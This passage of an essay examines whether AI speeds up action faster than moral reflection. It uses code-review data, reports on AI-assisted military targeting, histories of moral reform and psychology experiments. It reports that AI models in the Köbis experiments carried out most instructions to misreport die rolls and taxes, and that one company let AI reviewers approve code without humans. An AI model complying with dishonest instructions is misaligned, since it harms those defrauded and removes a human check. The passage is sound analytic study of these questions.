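Even when review is required, reviewers can end up skipping more of it as work piles up. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers examine an AI's draft only if the risk of an error is high enough to justify delaying everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, a sensible reviewer raises that threshold. In one of their calculations, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts become more common, so more doubtful drafts pass unread. The reviewers are weighing one delay against another, not being lazy or biased, and an official with a hundred files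 to review would probably do the same.

### Does competition forbid waiting?

Sandberg's strongest examples come from contests in which the fastest competitor takes nearly everything. Estimates of the value of a one-millisecond advantage in share trading range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. He also cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to build unsafe AI, and knowing each other's progress increases the danger.

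But a principal with a long enough lead can wait. In the project above, a nine-day head start allows enough time for full reflection, even when competing with a rival who does almost none. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country could build up a large lead and use it to go slowly through the most dangerous period. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development so that social structures can keep up. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed separating deliberation from competition altogether.

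Much hurry has nothing to do with competition. DOGE had no competitor in canceling humanities grants, and HUD had none in deleting housing rules. In cases like these, a principal could wait without losing much but chooses not to. That makes the pressure easier to relieve than pressure from a race, at least if someone has the authority to insist on waiting.

Waiting can also be the more dangerous choice. Sandberg uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which last as long as a situation does, and transition risks, which come with getting out of it. The standing possibility of nuclear war is a state risk, and a radical disarmament deal might end it but involve a dangerous transition. More time to prepare makes a transition safer, but the state risk continues during that time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% each year, the chance of one during ten years of careful thought is nearly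 10%.

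## What AI has sped up and what it has not

Premise 1 of the argument, that AI greatly speeds up execution, is easiest to test in software, because programmers' tools record when each change was made, who checked it, and whether they commented on it. There are no comparable records for moral questions, so code review has to serve as a rough stand-in for human judgement when work speeds up.

### Programmers and their reviewers

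In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Because developers took up AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months.

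By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI, at that April's level of use, multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. About 12% came when the developer first started using it, and the rest came with months of use. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

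The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests had tripled, so by these percentages the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. In the queue model, M grew mainly because more people reviewed, and hardly at all because each person could review more.

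Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these checks miss many defects and problems that take a long time to appear. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or much of the human review may have been unnecessary. The study therefore shows human judgement playing a smaller part as execution speeds up, but it does not support premise 4, that choices made without reflection are worse.

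The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, where AI helped most, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound. But in a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools. METR (2026) now thinks developers are probably faster with AI, but calls the data from its follow-up unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably makes the speed-up look smaller than it is. On this evidence, AI makes ordinary programming perhaps one and a half to two times as fast under good conditions, far below Sumner's estimate for Bun.

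### From code to released software

Merged code still has to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to trace AI's effect through the later stages of software production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

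The effect of AI coding tools shrinks at nearly every stage from writing code to releasing it. A developer who adopts all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, produces an estimated 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). The same developer works on only 1.5 times as many projects and publishes 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people install.

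Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with a single stage gives an idea of what this number implies:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code coming in, H is the human effort that turns it into a product, and Y is the finished output. All three equal 1 at the start. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, but the equal weights are only an illustration. If H stays the same, doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even an infinite X raises it by only 26%.

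The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. Since mid-2025, new apps have appeared faster in Apple's App Store, the Chrome Web Store and, to a lesser extent, Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

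This is the best evidence against the argument so far, because it suggests that people can do individual tasks much faster while events speed up only a little. Thirty per cent more releases is far less than a century of change in ten years. But a release can contain more changes than it used to, so the count may understate how much the software has changed. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, and DOGE and HUD used AI for similarly internal decisions.

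The two studies also show that people can bypass a slow human stage. On GitHub, the later stages seem to have limited output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review was becoming a bottleneck too, and AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The company responded by sending more work to automated reviewers, and in some cases it let them approve changes on their own. Moral reflection would be even easier to bypass than code review.

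### AI laboratories' own figures

AI companies report larger changes in their own work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They also measure Claude's share of the work rather than how fast the work gets done. If Claude writes most of the code but people still spend as long choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them, the next model may arrive only slightly sooner.

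### Lavender and the twenty seconds

Some reports from war describe how many seconds a person spent on a decision to kill. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister outlet, Local Call, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of Lavender, a system that he said the Israeli army had used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. A source in the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024) said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, "just to make sure the Lavender-marked target is male". An officer quoted in The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly* said he approved dozens of targets a day and thought he had added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to a later article in +972 Magazine, officers knew that Lavender misidentified some people.

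The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using AI to identify militants. In its reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the likely harm to civilians. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The reply also does not say how long analysts spend examining a target. The IDF's account and the officers' accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did.

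The 20-second figure should carry only moderate weight. The newspapers that repeated it drew on the same six officers, whom Abraham did not name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. It still concludes from the available evidence that the army's use of AI has been more about speed than accuracy.

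Even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each target, a shortage of time may not be the reason. At that rate, an officer who approved fifty targets a day would have spent about 17 minutes on them. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, he could have taken much longer over each one. According to Abraham, the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check the underlying intelligence thoroughly. Lavender made it possible to produce so many targets, but the army's leaders decided how much attention each would get.

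### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that Maven can turn an observed threat into a set of options for striking it and present them to a commander. At the time, Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which let users ask it questions in ordinary language.

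The US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. Jessica Dorsey, who studies AI and the law of war at Utrecht University, told a reporter quoted in Banker.bg's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026) that American forces hit about 2,000 targets in Iran in four days. The coalition against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria hit about that many in its first six months, she said.

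It is unclear how much of the difference is due to AI. An all-out attack on a state's armed forces usually begins faster than a campaign in support of local troops, whatever software the planners use. Newsmax assumes that Maven played a central part, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. That does not show how many would have happened later, or not at all, without Maven.

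Reports on the time per target are also rough. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that going from finding a target to hitting it used to take up to 72 hours and now takes a few hours, though humans still "pulled the trigger". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who heads the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, wants 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or reject, according to Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that draws on the *Financial Times*. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds to judge each target, while a hundred people sharing the work would each have six minutes.

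About 20 people now do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which relays American newspapers. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each. This does not measure what officers did in Iran, because Whitworth was describing a goal, the figure of 20 people is second-hand, and the two figures do not describe the same work.

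The worst known mistake of the campaign was the strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls between 7 and 12. Money.bg reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found an American cruise missile had probably hit the school. People familiar with the findings said the planners had relied on outdated coordinates. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and its bright murals were visible in public satellite images. Someone with a few minutes to check a recent image might have noticed that the building was a school. However, Banker.bg says it is unclear what part, if any, AI played in the strike. Slower targeting has also produced this kind of error. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because, by the American account, the CIA had the wrong address for a Yugoslav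 arms agency.

The war itself did not go faster. In November 2026, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The targeting systems helped them find more targets but did not help them judge whether hitting more targets would win the war.

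As in the software findings, the gain was huge in the task and small in the result. But hardly anyone suffers if a developer writes 17 times as much code and most of it never reaches a user, whereas an air strike kills people whether or not it brings victory closer. This matters for premise 3 because a slow human stage protects people only if it comes before the irreversible step, as a careful check of a target would. In Iran, the slow part came afterwards, when the governments had to turn thousands of completed strikes into a settlement.

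### Delegating a task that tempts people to cheat

One of the Israeli officers told Abraham that people in his unit had lost relatives or friends in the attacks of 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. His remark is about distance from the act rather than lack of time. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments that also measured moral distance, not speed.

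In the basic experiment, participants privately watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could gain by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they had to give it an explicit rule stating which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose a set of example data to train it, about half were. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose honesty. The researchers argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

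The lowest figure may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven positions, and if only the most accurate one counted as honest, a participant who chose at random would have been classified as honest about 14% of the time. But the researchers got the same main results with a continuous measure based on the reported rolls, so careless choices probably don't explain the whole effect.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either another person or an AI model. The die-roll results did not clearly show that people asked the AI to cheat more often than they asked the person. In a second game, where people declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the difference was small, with people telling human agents to declare 85% of the income on average and AI agents 83%.

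Human and AI agents differed far more. People obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 95% of them in the die-roll game and 60% in the tax game. Köbis and colleagues could reduce the models' compliance by adding a warning. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed directly after the user's instructions, worked best. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

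Slow undertakings used to give people time to object, and these experiments bear on such objections even though nobody in them was short of time. Most of the human agents objected when someone told them to cheat fully. Replacing them with an obedient AI would remove that check even if the AI worked no faster than they did.

### What nobody has timed

None of these studies measures moral reflection. Demirer and colleagues counted releases, He and colleagues counted comments on code, and the officers who talked about Lavender estimated how many seconds they spent on each approval. Even the 20-second estimate lacks a baseline, because +972 Magazine reports that the AI systems could generate more targets in a day than people could in a year, but not how long officers spent on each target before the systems existed. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether AI reduced the time for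 judgement or approvals had always been brief.

Time is also a poor measure of quality, as with HUD's public comments. A committee can meet for months without asking whether a project is right, while an experienced nurse may see within seconds that a patient has not really consented.

To test premise 2 directly, researchers would have to compare similar decisions made with and without AI. They would need to record when somebody first raised the moral question, how long people discussed it before acting, and whether they heard from those affected. They would also need a way to judge the quality of the discussion. The patent examiners Naito describes are easier to study because courts later rule on whether a patent was valid. For most moral decisions, the nearest substitute would be to wait a year or more and ask the people responsible and the people affected whether they still thought the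 choice was right.

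## How long moral change has taken and what drove it

Nobody has timed moral reflection, but historians can date the steps by which whole societies changed their moral views. Many of these changes took generations, which seems to support premise 2, that AI speeds up reflection less than execution. But the dates don't show how much of that time people spent thinking. Whether a change could have happened faster depends on what was delaying it.

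### Four changes and their dates

| Change | Early argument | Organised campaign | Law | Majority belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain abolishes slavery | 1688 | 1787 | 1807 (slave trade), 1833 (slavery) | No polls; mass petitions from 1788 |
| British women get the vote | 1792 | 1866 | 1918 (some women), 1928 (equal terms) | No polls; most MPs voting were in favour in 1897 |
| China gives up footbinding | 13th century | 1874 | 1912 | About 1908, among leading opinion |
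| The US accepts same-sex marriage | 1970 | 1990s | 2004 (first state), 2015 (nationwide) | 2011 |

The dates of the early arguments are the least certain. Quakers in Pennsylvania, then an English colony, protested against slavery in 1688, but the bishop Gregory of Nyssa had condemned owning people in the fourth century. According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), Britons who thought about the slave trade at all mostly saw it as a fact that could not be changed through most of the eighteenth century. In 1787 a small group in London began to campaign against it, and within a few years people across the country were petitioning Parliament and boycotting slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then held the campaign back until the 1800s.

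After 1807 the campaigners waited about ten years before they turned to slavery itself. They had expected it to decline once no new captives arrived, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine. When it didn't, they called for a register of slaves, then kinder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and finally immediate freedom.

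Mary Wollstonecraft hinted in 1792 that women should have representatives in government. The organised campaign in Britain dates from 1866, when John Stuart Mill took a petition with about 1,500 signatures to Parliament. In 1897, 1910 and 1911 most of the MPs who voted on a suffrage bill supported it, but none of these bills became law. Other countries made the same change at different speeds. New Zealand passed its law in 1893, about eight years after the main campaign began. Swiss women had a national suffrage association from 1909 but could not vote in federal elections until 1971, because the constitution required a referendum in which only men could vote.

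Footbinding was the Chinese custom of breaking and wrapping young girls' feet to keep them about four inches long. A thirteenth-century scholar, Che Ruoshui, asked what use it was to make small children suffer so much. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) recounts that China's Manchu rulers tried to ban the custom in 1665 and failed completely. Missionaries founded the first society against it in 1874, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet was 99% for 1889, 94% for 1899 and zero for 1919. These must be years of birth, as Big Think's *How to Change Society* presents them, because grown women's feet could not recover. The change was slower elsewhere. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, write that girls' feet stopped being bound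 in the mid-twentieth century.

Two men in Minneapolis applied for a marriage licence in 1970 and appealed the refusal all the way to the US Supreme Court, which dismissed their case in one sentence. Most gay organisations had other priorities until 1993, when Hawaii's highest court suggested that the state's ban might be unconstitutional. In Gallup's polls, support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 53% in 2011, the first majority, and to 71% in 2022 and 2023. It has since fallen to 65%, according to Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth*. FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports that the May 2026 poll had 1,001 respondents. A six-point fall is more than chance alone would usually produce in samples of that size.

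### Knowing that something is wrong

In the three older cases, a long time passed between the first arguments and the first campaign. Brown doubts that people spent that time working out what was right. He thinks hostility to slavery was already widespread in Britain by the 1780s but that hardly anyone acted on it. He compares this to eating meat today, which he thinks people know is cruel but keep doing because everyone else does. In his account, the American Revolution changed this. While Britain and its colonies were at peace, nearly everyone with power gained by keeping quiet about slavery, but once the two sides quarrelled, each found it useful to blame the other for it.

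If Brown is right, extra years of reflection would have done little for abolition before the 1770s. But he also gives arguments some credit, more than he did in his book on the subject. Defenders of slavery had long claimed that the enslaved were prisoners taken in just wars, whose captors had spared their lives. In the mid-eighteenth century, critics made this claim look ridiculous, which left people who already felt uneasy with fewer excuses.

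The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has a related explanation for why people suddenly start to act on old moral arguments. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he examines duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery, and finds that the moral objections to each were familiar long before it ended. He argues that these practices ended because they began to bring shame on the people who defended them. The reformer Kang Youwei told the Chinese emperor in 1898 that footbinding made foreigners laugh at China. British workers, in Appiah's account, came to see slavery as an insult to everyone who worked with their hands.

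Shame explains the timing better than the arguments do, but it is hard to separate from fear. Japan had defeated China in 1895, and Kang also argued that women with crippled feet bore weak sons who made poor soldiers.

### Which arguments gain ground

Pontus Strimling and his colleagues in Stockholm try to predict which moral opinions will spread. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) say that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty drive moral change. They reason that nearly everyone accepts that such arguments are relevant to morality, whereas arguments from authority, loyalty or purity persuade mostly conservatives. So when people change sides, more of them move towards the position with the better arguments about harm and fairness.

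In an earlier study, the group compared this prediction with 44 years of American polls and found that it fit closely. In a summary by Stockholm University, Strimling says support for gay rights rose fast because the arguments for them appeal to fairness, while the arguments against them appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

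A model with invented numbers shows what faster communication would do under this theory. Suppose that each year 4% of a position's opponents start to support it and 1% of its supporters stop. Support then moves towards 80%, where the two flows balance, and covers half the remaining distance about every 14 years. If people heard twice as many arguments, both rates would double. Support would then cover half the remaining distance about every seven years, but it would still settle at 80%.

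The theory is weaker when applied to longer histories, because Strimling's group asked present-day Americans which kinds of argument support each position, and their answers may reflect which side has been winning. In 1790, for example, a planter could complain that abolition would unfairly take his property, and many in Parliament agreed. Support for same-sex marriage has also fallen recently, contrary to the theory's prediction, but a few years' decline after decades of growth is weak evidence against a long-run trend.

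### Customs that nobody can leave alone

Many Chinese parents disliked footbinding but did it anyway, because a daughter with natural feet could not marry well. Mackie, borrowing an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, explains this as a convention, a practice that each family follows because the others do. A family that stops alone harms its daughter's chances of marrying well, but if enough families stop together, their daughters can still marry well.

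The societies therefore asked parents to promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise matters more than it seems to, because it lowers the share of families that must take part before others stop binding. Suppose a good marriage is worth 100 to a family and binding does 30 worth of harm through pain and illness (again, the numbers are only an illustration). If a share p of families will accept a bride with natural feet and every family accepts one with bound feet, binding is worth 100 − 30 = 70 and not binding is worth 100p, so families stop binding only when p is above 70%. If the families in that share also refuse brides with bound feet, binding is worth only 100(1 − p) − 30, and the threshold falls to 35%. Campaigners could reach that threshold quickly within a group of neighbours who marry one another.

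The convention theory explains why the ban of 1665 failed, why scholars' criticism had no visible effect in the nineteenth century, and why footbinding collapsed so fast in places like Tinghsien. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal had invented much the same pledge against female genital cutting without having heard of his article. Charles Efferson and colleagues (2015) tested whether the theory explained cutting in Sudan. If families had to match their neighbours, nearly everyone in a community should have done the same thing, but the researchers found families who cut living beside families who did not. Some harmful customs are probably conventions and others are not, so a method that ended one within a generation may do little against another.

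### Money and power

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were becoming less profitable and free trade was gaining support. Wyman-McCarthy writes that later research disproved the claim about profits, and Brown notes that the abolition movement began when the slave trade was at its height. William MacAskill adds in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending. Economic interests still affected the terms of abolition, since the people who had been enslaved got no compensation and most had to work as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

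Historians have a similar dispute about footbinding. Some think mothers bound their daughters' feet to keep them sitting still at spinning and weaving, which would explain why the custom ended when factories made that work worthless. *Bound feet*, an online encyclopaedia entry, reports that Shepherd (2018) challenged this explanation, finding no connection between handicrafts and the share of women with bound feet in Hebei, the province that includes Tinghsien.

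### Changing minds or replacing people

A society's opinion can shift because people change their minds or because the old die and the young think differently. Surveys of American attitudes to homosexuality make it possible to separate the two. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about sex between two adults of the same sex since 1973. The share who called it "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller split the rise with a simple formula:

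change ≈ b₁ × (T₂ − T₁) + b₂ × (C₂ − C₁)

T is the year of the survey and C is the average birth year of the adults in it. The slopes b₁ and b₂ come from regressing people's answers on survey year and birth year. The first term measures change among people born in the same year, and the second measures the effect of later generations replacing earlier ones.

| Period | Change within generations (points) | Change from replacement (points) |
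|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Replacement never added much more than half a point a year. At that rate, the rise from 13.6% in 1990 to 58.3% in 2018 would have taken nearly ninety years. It took 28 because people of all ages changed their minds. (The method cannot fully separate the effects of generation, age and period, so the split is approximate.)

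The Swiss referendums allow a cruder check on whether voters changed their minds. About 33% of the men who voted in 1959 supported women's suffrage, and about 66% did in 1971. Roughly a quarter of an electorate turns over in twelve years, so even if every man who left had been opposed and every newcomer in favour, turnover could have added only about 25 points. Unless changes in turnout explain the rest of the 33-point rise, many Swiss men changed their minds.

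Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, followed the same 1,378 Americans from 2008 to 2016 to find out why individuals change their views. People who came to know a gay friend or relative during those years became over 20 percentage points more likely to support full marriage rights. People who went to church less often or gained more education also became more supportive. Lee and Mutz also looked for effects of President Obama's support and of legalisation in people's own states, but found no evidence of either.

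Contact with gay people was the strongest influence measured, but the share of people with a gay friend or relative rose only from 64% to 71%. Together the measured influences account for about 4 points of the 13-point rise in support for same-sex marriage, so most of the change remains unexplained. Some of it may have come from ordinary reflection. According to The Society Pages, when the Pew Research Center asked people in 2013 why they had changed their minds, about a third said they knew someone gay, and a quarter mentioned getting older, becoming more open or thinking more about the issue. People are not always good at explaining their own opinions, though.

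Gay rights may be an exception. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 survey questions that the same Americans answered three times, two years apart. A real change of mind in the second round should persist in the third, whereas about half the people whose answer changed because of a slip or a passing mood should go back. For example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether abortion should be legal after rape. If none of them had really changed their minds, about 129 would have kept the new answer, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the surplus of 18 as lasting changes. The number is more likely about 37, because the 110 people who went back should be matched by about 110 who kept the new answer by chance, but that is still under 2% of the sample.

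On 75 of the 183 questions, they found no sign of lasting change. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Support for legal marijuana also rose a great deal in these years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Vaisey and Kiley used a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) and found that a model of fixed opinions fitted the data better in 71% of their tests, and a model of lasting change in 16%. Four years is a short time to look for changes of opinion, however, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to evidence from longer surveys that attitudes do shift after major events in people's lives.

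### What could go faster

Faster communication can speed up moral change when a shortage of arguments is holding it back, and AI tools for deliberation may help too. Eighteenth-century campaigners sent pamphlets by coach and waited months for news from Jamaica. Conventions can also collapse faster when people can quickly find out who else is willing to abandon them. In both cases, the delay came from getting information to people, which technology has already made much faster.

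Contact is harder to speed up. Someone has to decide to tell their family that they are gay, and the family has to live with the news for a while. Campaigners may also have to see how one reform turns out before they know what to ask for next, as the abolitionists did after 1807.

AI can't speed up the replacement of one generation by the next. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's imagined decade with a century's worth of inventions, less than a fifth of the adult population would be replaced. If people settle their views on a question by the age of thirty, opinion on it could barely change in that decade, however good the arguments were. Opinion would change even more slowly if medicine let people live much longer. This is the best historical support for premise 2, and it applies to a large share of the opinions that Kiley and Vaisey studied.

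### How far the past is a guide

The four histories may still make moral reflection look slower than it is. Most of the MPs who voted on women's suffrage in 1897 supported it, but British women did not get the vote that year, and Swiss women had to wait for men to agree. Enslaved people in Jamaica needed no time to conclude that slavery was wrong. Brown says British abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted. That claim is a little unfair, since Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, was a leading speaker and bestselling author in the movement. But most of the people affected had no way to make Parliament listen, and more time to think would not have changed that.

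The four changes in the table are also a biased sample, because they all ended well. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human breeding. Scientists, clergymen and progressive politicians took up the idea and saw it as moral progress. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, 24 years after Galton coined the word. None of the four changes went from early argument to law that quickly. Over the following decades, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. The American temperance movement, whose pledge to give up alcohol was the model for the pledge against footbinding, won national Prohibition, but the United States repealed it after less than 14 years.

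Opinion can also turn back within a few years. Gallup found that Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 41% in 2025 and 37% in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 62% of all Americans now consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable, down from 71% in 2022. Whether someone sees the rise or the fall as moral regress depends on their view of same-sex relationships, so the speed of a change doesn't indicate whether it is good.

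The sample also leaves out changes that have not happened. Philosophers have argued against killing animals for food since antiquity, yet the world eats more meat than ever. An average can only include completed changes, so it makes moral change look faster and more reliable than it has been.

MacAskill thinks even abolition could easily have failed to happen. He points out that slavery existed in most large civilisations and that only one movement ever turned the world against it. Liberal societies also long tolerated related practices, such as forced labour in prisons. He relies heavily on Brown, who called the British movement a historical accident in *Moral Capital* (2006). Brown is more careful in an interview, where he still denies that abolition was inevitable but adds, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent".

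Another historian of slavery, David Eltis, thinks abolition became very likely once people in north-western Europe believed in equal rights. Some evidence supports him: Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, seven years before the London campaign began, and enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolt in the 1790s. Neither case was fully independent, because Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic wrote to each other and the Haitian rebels knew of the French Revolution. Abolitions after 1815 can't be treated as independent either, because Britain was using its navy and diplomats to spread its own.

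The disagreement affects whether waiting is worthwhile. If Eltis is right, a society that puts off an important choice for fifty years will probably make it with better values. On MacAskill's view, its values could just as well be worse by then, and what people do in the meantime matters more than how long they wait. The campaigners against slavery had little idea how long abolition would take. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the fight in Parliament, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years. Parliament voted to abolish it nine years later.

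## What hurry does to moral judgement

Premise 4 is that choices people make without reflection are worse on average. We can't test this by rerunning historical events such as the campaign against slavery, but psychologists can hurry one group of people and compare their choices with those of a similar group that isn't hurried. They have done this in studies of helping strangers, life-and-death dilemmas, sharing money and cheating. Several of the best-known results have not held up in larger studies, and even the sounder ones are hard to apply to choices that take weeks.

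### Seminarians in a hurry

In December 1970 two Princeton psychologists asked students at a nearby seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it. Some had to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man and an outsider stops to help, and the others about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, some to go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. The psychologists had arranged for a man to sit slumped in a doorway along the route, and to cough and groan as each student passed.

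Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, report what 40 students did. They counted anyone who stopped for the man or told someone about him as having helped. (The group sizes below follow from the averages they published.)

| Hurry | Students | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Medium | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The drop is steep, but it depends on very few people. If a second student in the high-hurry group had helped, the difference between that group and the low-hurry group would not have been statistically significant. Of the students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of 40 is too small to show that the topic had no effect.

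Almost all the students said afterwards that they remembered the man as possibly needing help, but many had not realized this as they walked past. Hurry had kept them from seeing that they had a moral choice to make. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because someone was waiting for them, so they were torn between two obligations. A 1978 follow-up by Batson and colleagues supports this explanation, since hurry mainly reduced helping among students who thought the experimenter badly needed them.

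Both explanations matter for premise 4. A person who doesn't notice a moral question can't reflect on it, however well they reason. The students who did notice may have reasoned well and given more weight to a promise.

### Dilemmas and two kinds of thinking

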